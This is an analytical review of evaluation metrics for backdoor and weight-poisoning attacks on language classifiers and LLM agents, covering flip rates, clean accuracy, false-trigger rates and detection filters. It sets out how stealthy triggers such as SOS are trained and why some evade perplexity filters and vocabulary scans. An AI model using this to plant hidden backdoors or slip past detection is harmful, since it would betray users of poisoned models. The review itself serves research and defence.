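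The metric has two weaknesses. It takes the absolute value of the difference, so an attack that made the model *less* likely to choose the target class would get a positive score. More seriously, the difference can't exceed the share of triggered sentences that the clean model classifies correctly. If a clean model already misclassifies 80% of them, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. The Bible-style attack added 14.7 points, about three quarters of what was possible, so the backdoor was fairly effective on the sentences that the clean model got right. A low difference therefore shows that poisoning added little, but the backdoor may still work well. Publishing both rates avoids this problem, and readers can still calculate the difference.

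### How far the objection reaches rare words

Shen and colleagues tested only data-poisoning attacks. The argument for a clean baseline also applies to weight poisoning, since in both cases we need to know how many errors an unpoisoned model would make on the same inputs.

The correction is small for rare-word triggers, though, because inserting a nonsense token changes a sentence far less than paraphrasing it does. Shen and colleagues found that clean models put only 8% to 9% of inputs with these triggers in the target class, while poisoned models put 100% there. With full data knowledge, Kurita and colleagues' RIPPLES attack exceeded the clean model's score by 95.8 points on SST-2 and 92.7 on OffensEval, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the flips.

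The objection matters more when the LFR is low, which can happen in weight poisoning because the user's fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor. As the backdoor weakens, the LFR falls towards the clean model's LFR rather than zero. An LFR of 10% might then mean that the backdoor still works on a few inputs or that it is gone. Telling the two apart requires a fairly precise baseline, and the published ones aren't precise enough. Shen and colleagues' clean BERT had an LFR of 8.9% with rare words on SST-2, about twice the 4.2% that Kurita and colleagues measured on a dataset of the same name.

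Some later papers leave the baseline out. In *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) use a language model to continue each input, and the continuation serves as the trigger. Their printed triggers for film reviews include "It is a very sad story" and "We are not interested in it". These sentences express sentiment, so they could sway a clean classifier. The attack succeeded on 93.8% of SST-2 inputs, but the paper gives no success rate for the clean model. As a partial control, they attached continuations written for different reviews, and the poisoned model still gave the correct label 88.9% of the time. However, they had trained it to ignore mismatched continuations, so this doesn't show how an ordinary classifier would react.

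### Sampling error and repeated runs

A trigger that flips all 428 test sentences may still fail on others. The 95% confidence interval for its flip rate runs from 99.1% to 100%, and if the true rate were at the lower end, the trigger would still have about a one-in-forty chance of flipping all 428. For 240 flips out of 240 offensive tweets, the interval starts at 98.5%. The clean model's 18 sentences out of 428 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 7%.

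These margins don't affect the main finding, but they affect some rankings. With IMDb as the proxy, RIPPLe's 99.8% and RIPPLES's 100% differ by one sentence, which is no evidence that either is better. On OffensEval with Jigsaw as the proxy, assuming the test set had 240 tweets, RIPPLe flipped 193 and BadNet flipped 178. If the two models' errors were independent, that gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. RIPPLES flipped 232, and its lead over both is too large to be explained by chance.

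The intervals describe a single fine-tuned model and cover only the variation from which sentences happened to be in the test set. Fine-tuning the same weights again with the examples in a different order would produce a slightly different model with its own flip rate. Kurita and colleagues report one number per setting with no spread, but their runs on OffensEval probably did vary, because they say they gradually reduced the learning rate to stabilise results there. Gupta and colleagues report a spread for each rate. Most are two points or less, but one variant of their own attack scored 63.3% on hate speech with a spread of 6.4. Rates in the middle of the scale can vary more than rates at 100%.

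Kurita and colleagues repeated one test in their 2020 experiments, which examined the effect of the trigger's position. They poisoned SST-2 five times, using different random seeds to vary where the trigger appeared in the sentences. The LFR was 100% every time and clean accuracy was 92.3%, with a standard deviation below 0.01%. They conclude that position has minimal effect.

That standard deviation is suspiciously small. One sentence out of 872 is 0.11 percentage points, so if a single run had got one more sentence right than the others, the deviation would have been above 0.01%. All five runs must have classified the same number of clean sentences correctly, which is very unlikely for five separate fine-tuning runs. The most likely explanation is that the seeds changed only where the triggers went in the test sentences and the model stayed the same, in which case the test doesn't measure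 how much the LFR varies between fine-tuning runs. The figure could also be a proportion mislabelled as a percentage, which would make it one percentage point.

The test also covers only one dataset of short sentences with one trigger in each, and the accuracy matches that of RIPPLES with full data knowledge, the easiest setting for the attacker. Every run was at the ceiling, so a small effect of trigger position couldn't have shown up. A better test would use a setting where the attack only partly works, such as RIPPLe on OffensEval with Jigsaw as the proxy, and would fine-tune afresh for each seed.

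### Number of triggers and the true label

LFR also depends on how many triggers the evaluator inserts, as Li and colleagues' results on IMDb showed. Two flip rates are comparable only if the papers used similar numbers of triggers. Counting how many insertions each input needs before its label flips would give more information than a single rate.

LFR also depends on the choice of trigger. Kurita and colleagues drew triggers at random from their five strings and pooled the results. Pooling doesn't matter at 100%, since every string must have worked. But a pooled rate of 60% could mean that each string works on about 60% of inputs, or that three always work and two never do. In the second case, an attacker who found out which three work could then succeed every time, so a moderate LFR may understate the danger.

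A flip is a success for the attacker only if the input's true label stays the same after the trigger is added. Gupta and colleagues checked this for the stealthier attacks by having people label 60 triggered SST-2 sentences from each. The original label still applied to 80% of the style rewrites, 78% of the sentences from their own method, which adds or substitutes ordinary words, and only 62% of the syntactic paraphrases. One of the original sentences says that John Leguizamo may be a dramatic actor, "just not in this movie". The syntactic version is "If Mr. Leguizamo can be a dramatic actor, he can be a comedian", which no longer contains the criticism. If a classifier labels that version positive, the evaluator wrongly counts a successful attack.

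Rare-word triggers largely avoid this problem. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose keywords that don't alter the meaning, and they didn't ask anyone to check, but inserting "cf" is unlikely to turn a bad review into a good one. Their company names probably avoid the problem too, since adding "Airbnb" to a complaint about a film doesn't make it praise.

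## Clean accuracy and macro F1

If a backdoored spam filter sorts mail badly, the company using it will try a different model, and the attacker will lose the backdoor. A stealthy attack should therefore keep the model's original accuracy, as Gupta and Krishna argue in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023).

The size of the change a victim would notice depends on what they can compare the model with. Most users have no clean reference model and can only go by published results, so they could easily miss a one-point loss but not a fifty-point loss. Researchers have a clean reference model, which allows a stricter test. Kurita and colleagues claim that their poisoned models pass it, describing them as "indistinguishable from a non-poisoned model" in task performance.

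### Accuracy for sentiment, macro F1 for the rest

Kurita and colleagues measure clean performance by accuracy on SST-2 and by macro F1 on OffensEval and Enron, but don't explain the choice. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) use the same metrics on the same three tasks and say that OffensEval and Enron have unbalanced labels.

For each class, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the class's examples that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so every class counts equally regardless of its size.

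The advantage over accuracy is easiest to see with a spam filter that calls every message legitimate. If p is the share of messages that really are legitimate, the two classes score as follows:

- For "legitimate", recall is 1 and precision is p, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p).
- For "spam", the filter finds nothing, so F1 is 0.

In a two-class task, a classifier that always predicts the majority class has an accuracy of p and a macro F1 of p/(1 + p), where p is that class's share of the test set. The OffensEval test partition has 620 inoffensive tweets out of 860, so always predicting "inoffensive" gives an accuracy of 72% but a macro F1 of only 42%. This is a good reason to prefer macro F1 on OffensEval, but *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports plain accuracy on it.

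The explanation doesn't fit Enron, which is 51% spam. A filter that let every email through would have an accuracy of 49% and a macro F1 of 33, both of which are clearly poor.

### The Enron results

Enron is where clean performance matters most in the 2020 experiments. Kurita and colleagues report these scores, with flip rates in percent and macro F1 out of 100:

| Attacker's data | Method | Label flip rate | Macro F1 |
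|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean model | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| Enron (full data knowledge) | BadNet | 97.1 | 41.0 |
| Enron (full data knowledge) | RIPPLe | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| Enron (full data knowledge) | RIPPLES | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Lingspam | BadNet | 97.3 | 41.0 |
| Lingspam | RIPPLe | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| Lingspam | RIPPLES | 60.5 | 68.8 |

BadNet has by far the highest flip rate, but its macro F1 of 41.0 shows that the filter is broken, as Kurita and colleagues acknowledge. The filter doesn't quite pass everything, since one that did would flip 100% of spam and, with evenly balanced classes, score 33. Such a filter would score 41.0 only if 69.5% of the test messages were legitimate. Kurita and colleagues don't give the class balance of their split, but Gupta and Krishna used the same split, and one of their attacks left a filter with an accuracy of 52.5%, about what a constant answer would score if the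 classes were nearly even.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the triggers contributed. If 51% of the test messages are spam and BadNet's filter classifies all legitimate mail correctly, a macro F1 of 41.0 means the filter catches about 8% of ordinary spam and lets the other 92% through without any trigger. Adding thirty triggers to each message raises the share let through to 97.1%. On these assumptions, the backdoor accounts for about five points of the flip rate, and the filter's failure to catch ordinary spam accounts for the rest.

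Oddly, the filter was still broken after fine-tuning on thousands of clean emails. Kurita and colleagues mention that training on spam diverged when they raised the learning rate above their default. The default may already have been close to the rate at which training diverges, which may be why the BadNet runs failed. It's hard to tell with one run per setting.

RIPPLe with full data knowledge leaves the filter usable but flips only 0.4% of spam, the same share as the clean model, so there is no sign of a backdoor. RIPPLES with full data knowledge is the only attack in the table that both flips a large share of spam and leaves the filter usable.

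With Lingspam as the proxy, RIPPLES flips slightly more spam than it does with full data knowledge, but macro F1 falls by 30 points. A company that expected a score near 99 would not deploy this filter. The 60.5% is also hard to interpret, because macro F1 doesn't show which class suffered. With 51% spam, two very different filters would score 68.8:

- One passes every legitimate message and lets through about 57% of ordinary spam.
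- The other catches all spam and also blocks about 58% of legitimate mail.

If the RIPPLES filter resembles the first, nearly all of its flips would have happened without a trigger, but if it resembles the second, the triggers probably caused nearly all of them. The RIPPLe result suggests that at least some of the damage can come from errors on legitimate mail, since that filter has almost the same macro F1 but lets only 24.5% of triggered spam through. Published recall for each class would have shown which of the two the RIPPLES filter resembles.

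Later results make it unlikely that a trade-off between backdoor success and filter performance is inherent to Enron. Zhang and colleagues poisoned BERT during pretraining, without any data from the user's task, by training it to produce a fixed internal vector whenever a trigger appears. After fine-tuning on Enron, their best trigger for "not spam" flipped 92.5% of spam, and macro F1 was 98.7, the same as for their clean model. The 92.5% is somewhat inflated because they fine-tuned with five random seeds and took the best success rate for each label, but it is still far above 57.8%.

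Gupta and Krishna found another case where a high attack success rate came with low accuracy. They poisoned the user's training data without changing any labels, and on Enron they needed more than 10,000 poisoned messages to push the success rate above 99.5%. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%. They attribute the drop to the label imbalance created by the extra messages. A more efficient version of the attack reached the same success rate with an accuracy of 99.3%.

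### Differences on 872 sentences

On SST-2 the differences are much smaller. The clean model had an accuracy of 92.9%, and the poisoned models scored as follows, in percent:

| Attacker's data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (full data knowledge) | 91.5 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| IMDb | 83.1 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| Yelp | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Amazon | 91.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |

A classifier with 93% accuracy on 872 sentences has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 872), or about 0.86 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about ±1.7 points. If two models' errors were independent, their scores would have to differ by about 2.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

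That threshold is too strict here because all the models classified the same sentences and probably got many of the same ones wrong. The usual test for such paired results is McNemar's, which uses only the sentences that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Kurita and colleagues don't report how many there were. If there were 44, or 5% of the total, the threshold would be a difference of about 13 sentences, or 1.5 points.

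*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about SST-2. It estimated that, on the official test set of 1,821 sentences, two strong models must differ by about 1.02 points for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average improvement that researchers claimed was 0.57 points. The development set is less than half the size of the test set, so small differences are even harder to detect there.

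By these standards, BadNet with IMDb as the proxy clearly damaged the classifier. BadNet's loss of 2.1 points with Yelp as the proxy exceeds the paired threshold but not the independent one, and its other two losses, of 1.4 and 1.5 points, are borderline. None of the RIPPLe or RIPPLES models is more than 0.7 points (six sentences) below the clean model, so there is no point in ranking the two methods on these accuracies.

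BadNet comes last in all four settings, so it probably lowers BERT's sentiment accuracy more than the other attacks do. But Kurita and colleagues claim that RIPPLe and RIPPLES preserve clean performance better than BadNet on every task, which their own OffensEval results contradict. With Jigsaw as the proxy, BadNet had the highest macro F1, at 81.2, against 79.4 for RIPPLe, 80.7 for RIPPLES and 80.2 for the clean model. The sampling error on that test set is roughly 1.5 points, so this isn't evidence that BadNet is better either. On SST-2 with XLNet, BadNet was never more than 0.9 points below the clean model.

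"Indistinguishable" is therefore a fair description of the RIPPLES sentiment results in the sense that this test can't tell the models apart, but the models may not be equally good. Again assuming 44 disagreements, the measured loss of 0.6 points under full data knowledge is compatible with anything from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.1.

A larger test set would help, but it has to be separate from the training data. Gupta and Krishna considered 872 examples too few and set aside 6,735 from the SST-2 training data, which cuts the standard error to about 0.26 points. But the training data consists largely of phrases cut from the same sentences, so a random sample will often contain phrases from sentences the model has partly trained on. This may partly explain why their clean model scored 95.4%.

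### The two-point tolerance

The losses on sentiment are small partly because of how Kurita and colleagues chose their settings. When they tuned RIPPLe and RIPPLES on IMDb, they considered only settings that lowered clean performance by no more than two points. They kept those settings for the other datasets, except that they used a different penalty for spam.

This is what a sensible attacker would do, and it isn't a flaw in the attack. But it means that good clean performance on film reviews was a condition of selection, so it shouldn't come as a surprise. The results on other tasks are more informative, and there the tolerance gave no guarantee. Kurita and colleagues also limited BadNet's training steps because longer training cost more than two points on IMDb, yet BadNet lost 58 points on Enron. (They give the limit as 5,000 steps in the text and 1,250 in their table of settings.)

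A two-point drop in accuracy also increases errors proportionally more on some tasks than on others. For a spam filter with 99% accuracy, it triples the errors, from 1% of messages to 3%. For an offensive-language classifier with 80% accuracy, it increases errors by only a tenth, from 20% to 22%. A tolerance expressed as a relative increase in errors would be easier to apply across tasks.

### Which clean model to compare with

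Every loss so far is relative to a single clean model per task, fine-tuned once, so an unusually high or low score in that run would overstate or understate the damage to all the poisoned models. The clean model looks like a poor reference in one set of results, where Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet on SST-2 with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Its accuracy was 85.4%, and all twelve poisoned models beat it, by up to 5.5 points.

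The attacker's training may improve a classifier, even though poisoning itself is unlikely to. Half of the attacker's examples are ordinary labelled reviews without triggers, so a poisoned model has already had some training in sentiment classification before fine-tuning, unlike the clean model. The XLNet results fit this explanation. The three models poisoned on SST-2 itself, which were trained on no new reviews, beat the clean model by 0.2 to 1.2 points, while the nine poisoned on other review datasets beat it by 1.6 to 5.5 points. If this explanation is right, the extra training could also be hiding some of the harm from poisoning in the BERT results.

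*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) uses a baseline that would separate the two effects. It compares each poisoned model with a "never-poisoned twin", trained in the same way but with every poisoned example replaced by its unmodified original. In a weight-poisoning test, the twin would go through the attacker's training without triggers or false labels, and then through the user's fine-tuning. Any difference in clean performance between the two models would come from the poison and from random variation between runs.

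Xu and colleagues mainly studied how much accuracy image classifiers lose when someone tries to remove a backdoor. Their numbers don't carry over to sentiment or spam, but two of them show why the baseline matters. Across eleven runs, models with a BadNets backdoor were on average 2.06 points less accurate than their clean twins before any attempt at removal. Changing only the learning rate decay schedule moved the twins' accuracy by 2.6 to 2.7 points. Comparing against a clean model trained on a different schedule could therefore hide all of the accuracy loss from poisoning or make it look twice as large.

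An evaluation needs several poisoned models and several twins, even when each model shares a random seed with its twin. Xu and colleagues found that a shared seed fixes the data order and the schedule but doesn't make the two models similar enough to narrow the error margins.

### What the average leaves out

Even with the right baseline, a user who checks only overall scores can miss damage to a small group of inputs. If poisoning caused a model to misclassify all nine reviews of one kind in the SST-2 development set, accuracy would fall by about one point, which is within the sampling error. In an offensive-language filter, the group could be tweets in a particular dialect. Such damage can occur even if the attacker doesn't intend it.

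Accuracy and macro F1 also do not measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Both metrics use only the final label, so a correct answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with 99%. A company may use confidence scores to decide which messages to send to a human reviewer. If a poisoned filter were overconfident, fewer of its mistakes would reach the reviewer, even if its macro F1 matched the clean model's.

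Kurita and colleagues measured clean performance on held-out text from the dataset the user fine-tunes on. The poisoned filter scored 98.8 on Enron, so it still recognises Enron's mail, but clues in those mailboxes make that task easy. The poisoning could have damaged more general knowledge from pretraining that the filter doesn't need for Enron but would need for another company's mail or for later training. Testing the poisoned filter and an otherwise identical filter that was never poisoned on a second spam collection would be a simple way to check.

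## False-trigger rate

A backdoor that fires by accident can expose the attack, because ordinary users will see the errors and may work out the cause. The label flip rate (LFR) doesn't measure accidental firing, since evaluators always insert the complete trigger. Researchers therefore also measure a false-trigger rate (FTR), but they count different kinds of input, so the term covers three separate quantities.

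The *fragment rate* is how often part of a multi-word trigger sets off the backdoor:

fragment rate = (non-target inputs that the model puts in the target class once a fragment is inserted) / (all non-target inputs)

For example, the trigger might be a long sentence about a trip to the cinema, and a reviewer might happen to write half of it.

The *no-trigger rate* is how often the backdoor fires on inputs that contain no part of the trigger:

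no-trigger rate = (trigger-free inputs that produce the attacker's output) / (all trigger-free inputs)

An assistant with a backdoor triggered by a drug's name might carry out its hidden action when someone asks for a pancake recipe.

The *natural-trigger rate* is how often the complete trigger turns up in honest text and fires:

natural-trigger rate = (honest non-target inputs that contain the trigger and land in the target class) / (all honest non-target inputs)

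If "Airbnb" is the trigger, this includes every angry review of an Airbnb stay that the classifier labels positive.

The fragment rate covers only texts that contain the fragment, so a rate of 60% may be harmless if nobody writes those words. The natural-trigger rate also depends on how often people write the trigger, so even 0.1% can mean many errors a day on a busy site.

### Half a sentence is often enough

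Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "false triggered rate" in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They used it for the fragment rate, which is how often part of a trigger sentence activates the backdoor. They examined sentence triggers like those of Dai and Chen, who had tested each trigger sentence on 300 reviews that contained the whole sentence, so their test couldn't show how a model responds to part of it.

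On IMDb, the trigger was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Yang and colleagues inserted this sentence and five fragments of it into negative reviews and measured how many of the reviews a backdoored BERT labelled positive. They also tested three of the fragments on a clean model.

| Inserted text | Words | Clean model (%) | Backdoored model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
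| The complete trigger | 14 | 6.2 | 96.0 |
| I have watched this movie with my friends | 8 | 6.9 | 94.4 |
| I have watched this movie last weekend | 7 | 6.7 | 92.7 |
| My friends have watched this movie last weekend | 8 | not reported | 80.3 |
| I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 9 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
| My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema | 10 | not reported | 12.3 |

To find out why fragments of the trigger sentence activate the backdoor, they looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of a text. In the backdoored model's last layer, nearly all the attention went to the full trigger sentence rather than the review, and a fragment still drew a large share. They suggest that the backdoor activates once enough trigger words are present.

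In the IMDb results, the two longest fragments triggered the backdoor least often, so length alone doesn't explain the differences. "Last weekend" seems to matter more than "at a nearby cinema". The paper prints the ten-word fragment with "move" instead of "movie", and if the experiment had the same typo, it may explain some of the low rate. Fragments probably work at all because the poisoned reviews always contained the whole sentence and the clean ones rarely contained much of it, so nothing in training discouraged the model from responding to a part.

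### Training on fragments

Yang and colleagues then designed SOS, an attack that should fire only when several chosen words appear together. For IMDb, the words were "friends", "cinema" and "weekend".

1. Fine-tune a clean classifier.
2. Insert all three words at random positions in 10% of the non-target examples, and relabel these as the target class.
3. Insert each pair of the words, without the remaining one, into 10% of the examples of both classes, and keep the correct labels.
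4. Train on the examples from steps 2 and 3, updating only the embeddings of the three words.

Step 3 trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers. It has to use reviews from both classes, because a pair that appeared only in negative reviews would become a trigger for "negative".

The comparison covered SOS, sentence triggers and single rare words such as "cf" on five datasets. Every attack succeeded on at least 95.7% of triggered inputs, and the backdoored models scored within about 0.6 points of a clean model on clean inputs. The table gives, in percent, the average fragment rate and the detection success rate, which is how often a filter finds the trigger. The rare-word attack has no fragment rate because a single word has no fragments.

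| Dataset | Fragment rate, sentence | Fragment rate, SOS | Detection, rare word | Detection, sentence | Detection, SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 63.9 | 8.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Amazon | 55.2 | 4.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Yelp | 72.0 | 5.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Twitter | 88.0 | 8.9 | 69.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Jigsaw | 99.2 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The drop in the fragment rate is far too large to be noise. Some of the remaining errors under SOS are probably ordinary misclassifications, since the clean model already mislabelled about 6% to 7% of the IMDb reviews with fragments. The other datasets have no such baseline, so it isn't clear whether the 10.3% on Jigsaw includes any false triggers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of step 3, because SOS differs from the sentence attack in its scattered trigger words and embedding-only training, and either could have helped.

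Individual fragments vary widely around these averages. On Amazon, "I have bought it last weekend" flipped 99.9% of negative reviews, while "My friends have bought it from a store" flipped 6.8%. Yang and colleagues chose five fragments per dataset by hand and weighted them equally. On IMDb, they also tested other numbers of fragments, and the sentence attack's average was 75.6% with three and between 63.9% and 66.0% with five, seven or nine. The average is reasonably stable, but an attacker's risk of exposure depends more on the fragments people write most often. Weighting each fragment by its frequency in real reviews would give a better estimate of that risk.

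The fragment rate also excludes accidental uses of the complete trigger, which matter to users. When Yang and colleagues inserted everyday sentences containing all three SOS words, such as "My friends and me watched it at a cinema last weekend", about 96% of negative reviews flipped. They present this as an advantage because the attacker can vary the wording, but an honest reviewer could easily write such a sentence.

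Clean fine-tuning did not eliminate false triggers. After a user retrained the sentence-trigger models on a different dataset, the average fragment rate was 48.6% for Amazon to IMDb, 71.7% for Yelp to IMDb and 88.1% for Jigsaw to Twitter. SOS's fragment rate stayed between 8% and 9.2%, but for Yelp to IMDb its attack success rate fell to 40.2%. The low fragment rate is less impressive there because the backdoor had partly stopped working. Yang and colleagues think the SOS backdoor survived better from Amazon because Amazon contains more film reviews than Yelp.

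Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, reran SOS on Jigsaw and reported a 99.2% success rate. They give no fragment rate, but two of their defences offer an indirect check because they altered a random 30% of the content words in each comment. If the backdoor needs all three trigger words, it should survive in 0.7³, or about 34%, of cases, plus some ordinary errors. If any two are enough, it should survive in about 78%. The measured success rates were 34.1% when the defence deleted characters and 34.8% when it replaced words with BERT's predictions. Assuming they used three trigger words, as Yang and colleagues mostly did, this is good evidence that SOS needs the full set.

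### What the detection rate can detect

The filter behind the detection success rate deletes each word in turn and uses GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the remaining text. It then flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for a simpler model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words:

PPL(T without w) ≤ C · [TF(w) / p(a, b)]^(1/(m−1)) · PPL(T)^(m/(m−1))

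T is a text of m words, w is the deleted word, TF(w) is its frequency, p(a, b) is the probability of its two neighbours occurring side by side, and C is close to 1. When w is rare and its neighbours often occur together, as with "cf" in the middle of a phrase, the bound is low and deleting w should lower perplexity. Deleting a word that fits its sentence does not lower perplexity in this way.

Detection counts as successful for SOS if the filter flags any of the three trigger words, but for a sentence trigger the filter must flag more than half the sentence. This is nearly impossible on Twitter because the average tweet has 17 words and the trigger sentence has ten, so the filter flags two or three words when it would need to flag six. The 0.0% detection rate on Twitter follows from the scoring rule and is weak evidence of how natural the trigger looks.

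In Yang and colleagues' own results, "Here are my thoughts", four of the trigger's ten words, flipped 99.4% of tweets. This contradicts their justification for the rule, that the backdoor won't fire once more than half the trigger's words are gone. A filter would therefore have to remove even more of the sentence than the rule requires, so the conclusion that sentence triggers evade such a filter still seems right.

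The metric also doesn't measure what the filter does to clean text. Sagar and colleagues tested ONION, a perplexity filter of the same kind, against the SOS attack on the Jigsaw dataset. The attack's success rate fell to 67.8%, a much larger effect than a detection rate of 1.9% would suggest, but clean accuracy also fell, from 82.4% to 68.9%. The filter probably removed many ordinary words along with the triggers.

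Cui and colleagues use neither metric in the results of OpenBackdoor, their 2022 benchmark. One objection to these metrics is that neither applies to every attack. A fragment rate is only meaningful for triggers with several parts, and word-by-word deletion can't find a trigger that consists of a grammatical pattern or a writing style. A benchmark that compares all these attacks needs measures that apply to each of them. Cui and colleagues chose to measure how much the trigger increases perplexity and grammar errors, and how close the triggered text is in meaning to the original.

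The objection is fair, but all three replacements describe the attacker's text, while the fragment rate describes the effect on other users' text. Which attack looks best depends on which of these is measured. In OpenBackdoor's results on SST-2, inserting a sentence lowered perplexity by 142 points and added only 0.04 grammar errors on average, and Cui and colleagues rate it the stealthiest of four attacks. In the 2021 experiments, however, sentence triggers were the ones that ordinary users would keep setting off. It would be better to keep the fragment rate for multi-word triggers and leave it blank for single-word ones. Like the LFR, it needs a clean baseline, since even unpoisoned models in the benchmark put around 20% of triggered inputs in the target class.

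### Firing with no trigger at all

In a two-label classifier, it is hard to measure how often the backdoor activates without a trigger, because a stray activation looks like any other mistake. The evaluator can only compare the model's error rate with that of a clean model, and a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point would be too small to distinguish from sampling error on a test set like SST-2.

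The measurement is easier when the hidden behaviour is distinctive. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested backdoors in language models that can call external tools, where a false activation is a specific, recognisable sequence of tool calls. Their triggers are sets of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as "memory" and "care", and all the words have to appear in the user's query. They ran 5,000 general queries from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and report these false activations in percent:

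| Words in the trigger | Qwen-7B | Mistral-12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Four or five | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For Qwen-7B, lengthening the trigger from one word to two cut false activations from about 60 to 15, a drop too large to be chance. Each further word changed the count by only around five queries, which could be noise. Activation on triggered queries rose slightly with each added word, so longer triggers didn't make the backdoor less reliable.

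These rates apply to general queries. Someone who downloads a model for dementia carers will constantly ask about memory and care, and those queries would activate the backdoor because they contain the trigger. A few of the 5,000 queries may also have contained a trigger word by chance. If so, part of the improvement from one word to two is because word pairs are rarer in ordinary text, and the model may not have become any better at distinguishing the trigger from similar text.

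### Company names in honest reviews

The natural-trigger rate matters most when the trigger is a word that people use. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues tested the RIPPLES attack on SST-2, under full data knowledge, with the company names Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia as triggers. The label flip rate (LFR) was 100% and clean accuracy was 92%.

Neither the LFR nor clean accuracy measures how often honest reviews would trigger the backdoor. The researchers calculated the LFR on sentences into which they had inserted a name, so it measures the effect of a name but not how often names appear. They measured clean accuracy on film-review sentences, which rarely mention business software or graphics chips. Even if one of those sentences contained a name and its label flipped, accuracy would barely change.

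The missing number is the share of real reviews that name one of the companies. Kurita and colleagues don't estimate it, and it varies enormously between sites. Suppose a site classifies 100,000 reviews a day, of which 20% are negative, and negative reviews are as likely as positive ones to name a company. Suppose also that the backdoor flips every negative review containing a name, that a clean model would have mislabelled 4.2% of those anyway, and that the attacker posts ten triggered negative reviews a day. Then:

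extra errors per day = 100,000 × 0.20 × (share naming a company) × (1 − 0.042)

| Share of reviews naming a company | Honest negative reviews affected per day | Extra errors per day | Share of triggered negative reviews that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (a film site, say) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a general shopping site) | 20 | 19 | 67% |
| 1 in 50 (a technology or travel site) | 400 | 383 | 98% |

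The shares are guesses, but the same poisoned weights, with the same LFR and clean accuracy, could produce one accidental error every five days or 383 a day. Even the higher rate would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which a test on SST-2 couldn't detect. Someone who looked only at reviews of the five companies would notice immediately, because the classifier would label every complaint as praise.

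Whether accidental activations count as false triggers depends on what the attacker wants. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an institution could use the method to skew sentiment analysis in its own favour. That attacker benefits whenever an honest complaint is misclassified as positive, and the only drawback is the risk of discovery. An attacker who wants a secret way past a filter gains nothing from accidental activations.

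An evaluator could measure the missing part directly by collecting real negative reviews that mention each name and running them through the poisoned model and a clean one. This would also show whether a name that belongs in the sentence triggers the backdoor as reliably as one inserted at random.

### Scanning the vocabulary

Kurita and colleagues also propose a defence that uses word frequency and the chance of a flip, the two factors in the natural-trigger rate. The defender inserts each vocabulary word into a set of sample texts, measures the LFR and plots it against the word's frequency in a large corpus of books. A rare word that flips nearly every text is suspicious. Rarity matters because ordinary words such as "great" can also push a review towards "positive", but they are common.

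On SST-2 and OffensEval, the five triggers had much higher LFRs than other rare words, which clearly distinguished them. The distinction was less clear on Enron, where the weaker attack gave the triggers lower LFRs, closer to those of harmless words. The scan therefore works best against the strongest backdoors. All three tests used models poisoned with full data knowledge.

The book corpus is adequate for spotting odd words, but to estimate accidental triggering, the defender would need word frequencies from the text the classifier will process. "Nvidia", for example, is presumably rare in novels but common in computer reviews.

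Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated triggers, such as those made of several words, would call for better defences. SOS uses triggers of this kind, and the layerwise attack by Li and colleagues can too. With SOS on IMDb, a fragment containing only "weekend" flipped 6.3% of negative reviews, slightly less than the 6.7% for a clean model, so a scan of single words would probably find nothing unusual. Scanning BERT's roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries one at a time on the 428 negative SST-2 sentences takes about 13 million classifications, which is feasible. Scanning every set of three entries would take about 4.7 trillion for each sentence.

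## Persistence under different fine-tuning settings

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends heavily on the user's training settings. Kurita and colleagues' strongest attack flipped the predicted labels of all triggered SST-2 sentences at their default settings, but only 63.1% with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. A single persistence figure therefore reflects both the poisoned weights and the settings used to fine-tune them.

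### What one clean update does

The direction of each fine-tuning update depends on the gradient of the user's loss, which has one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Kurita and colleagues approximate the effect of one update on the backdoor loss L_P, the attacker's loss on triggered inputs:

change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

Here η is the learning rate, ∇L_P is the gradient of the backdoor loss and ∇L_FT is the gradient of the user's loss. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is negative, the update raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor.

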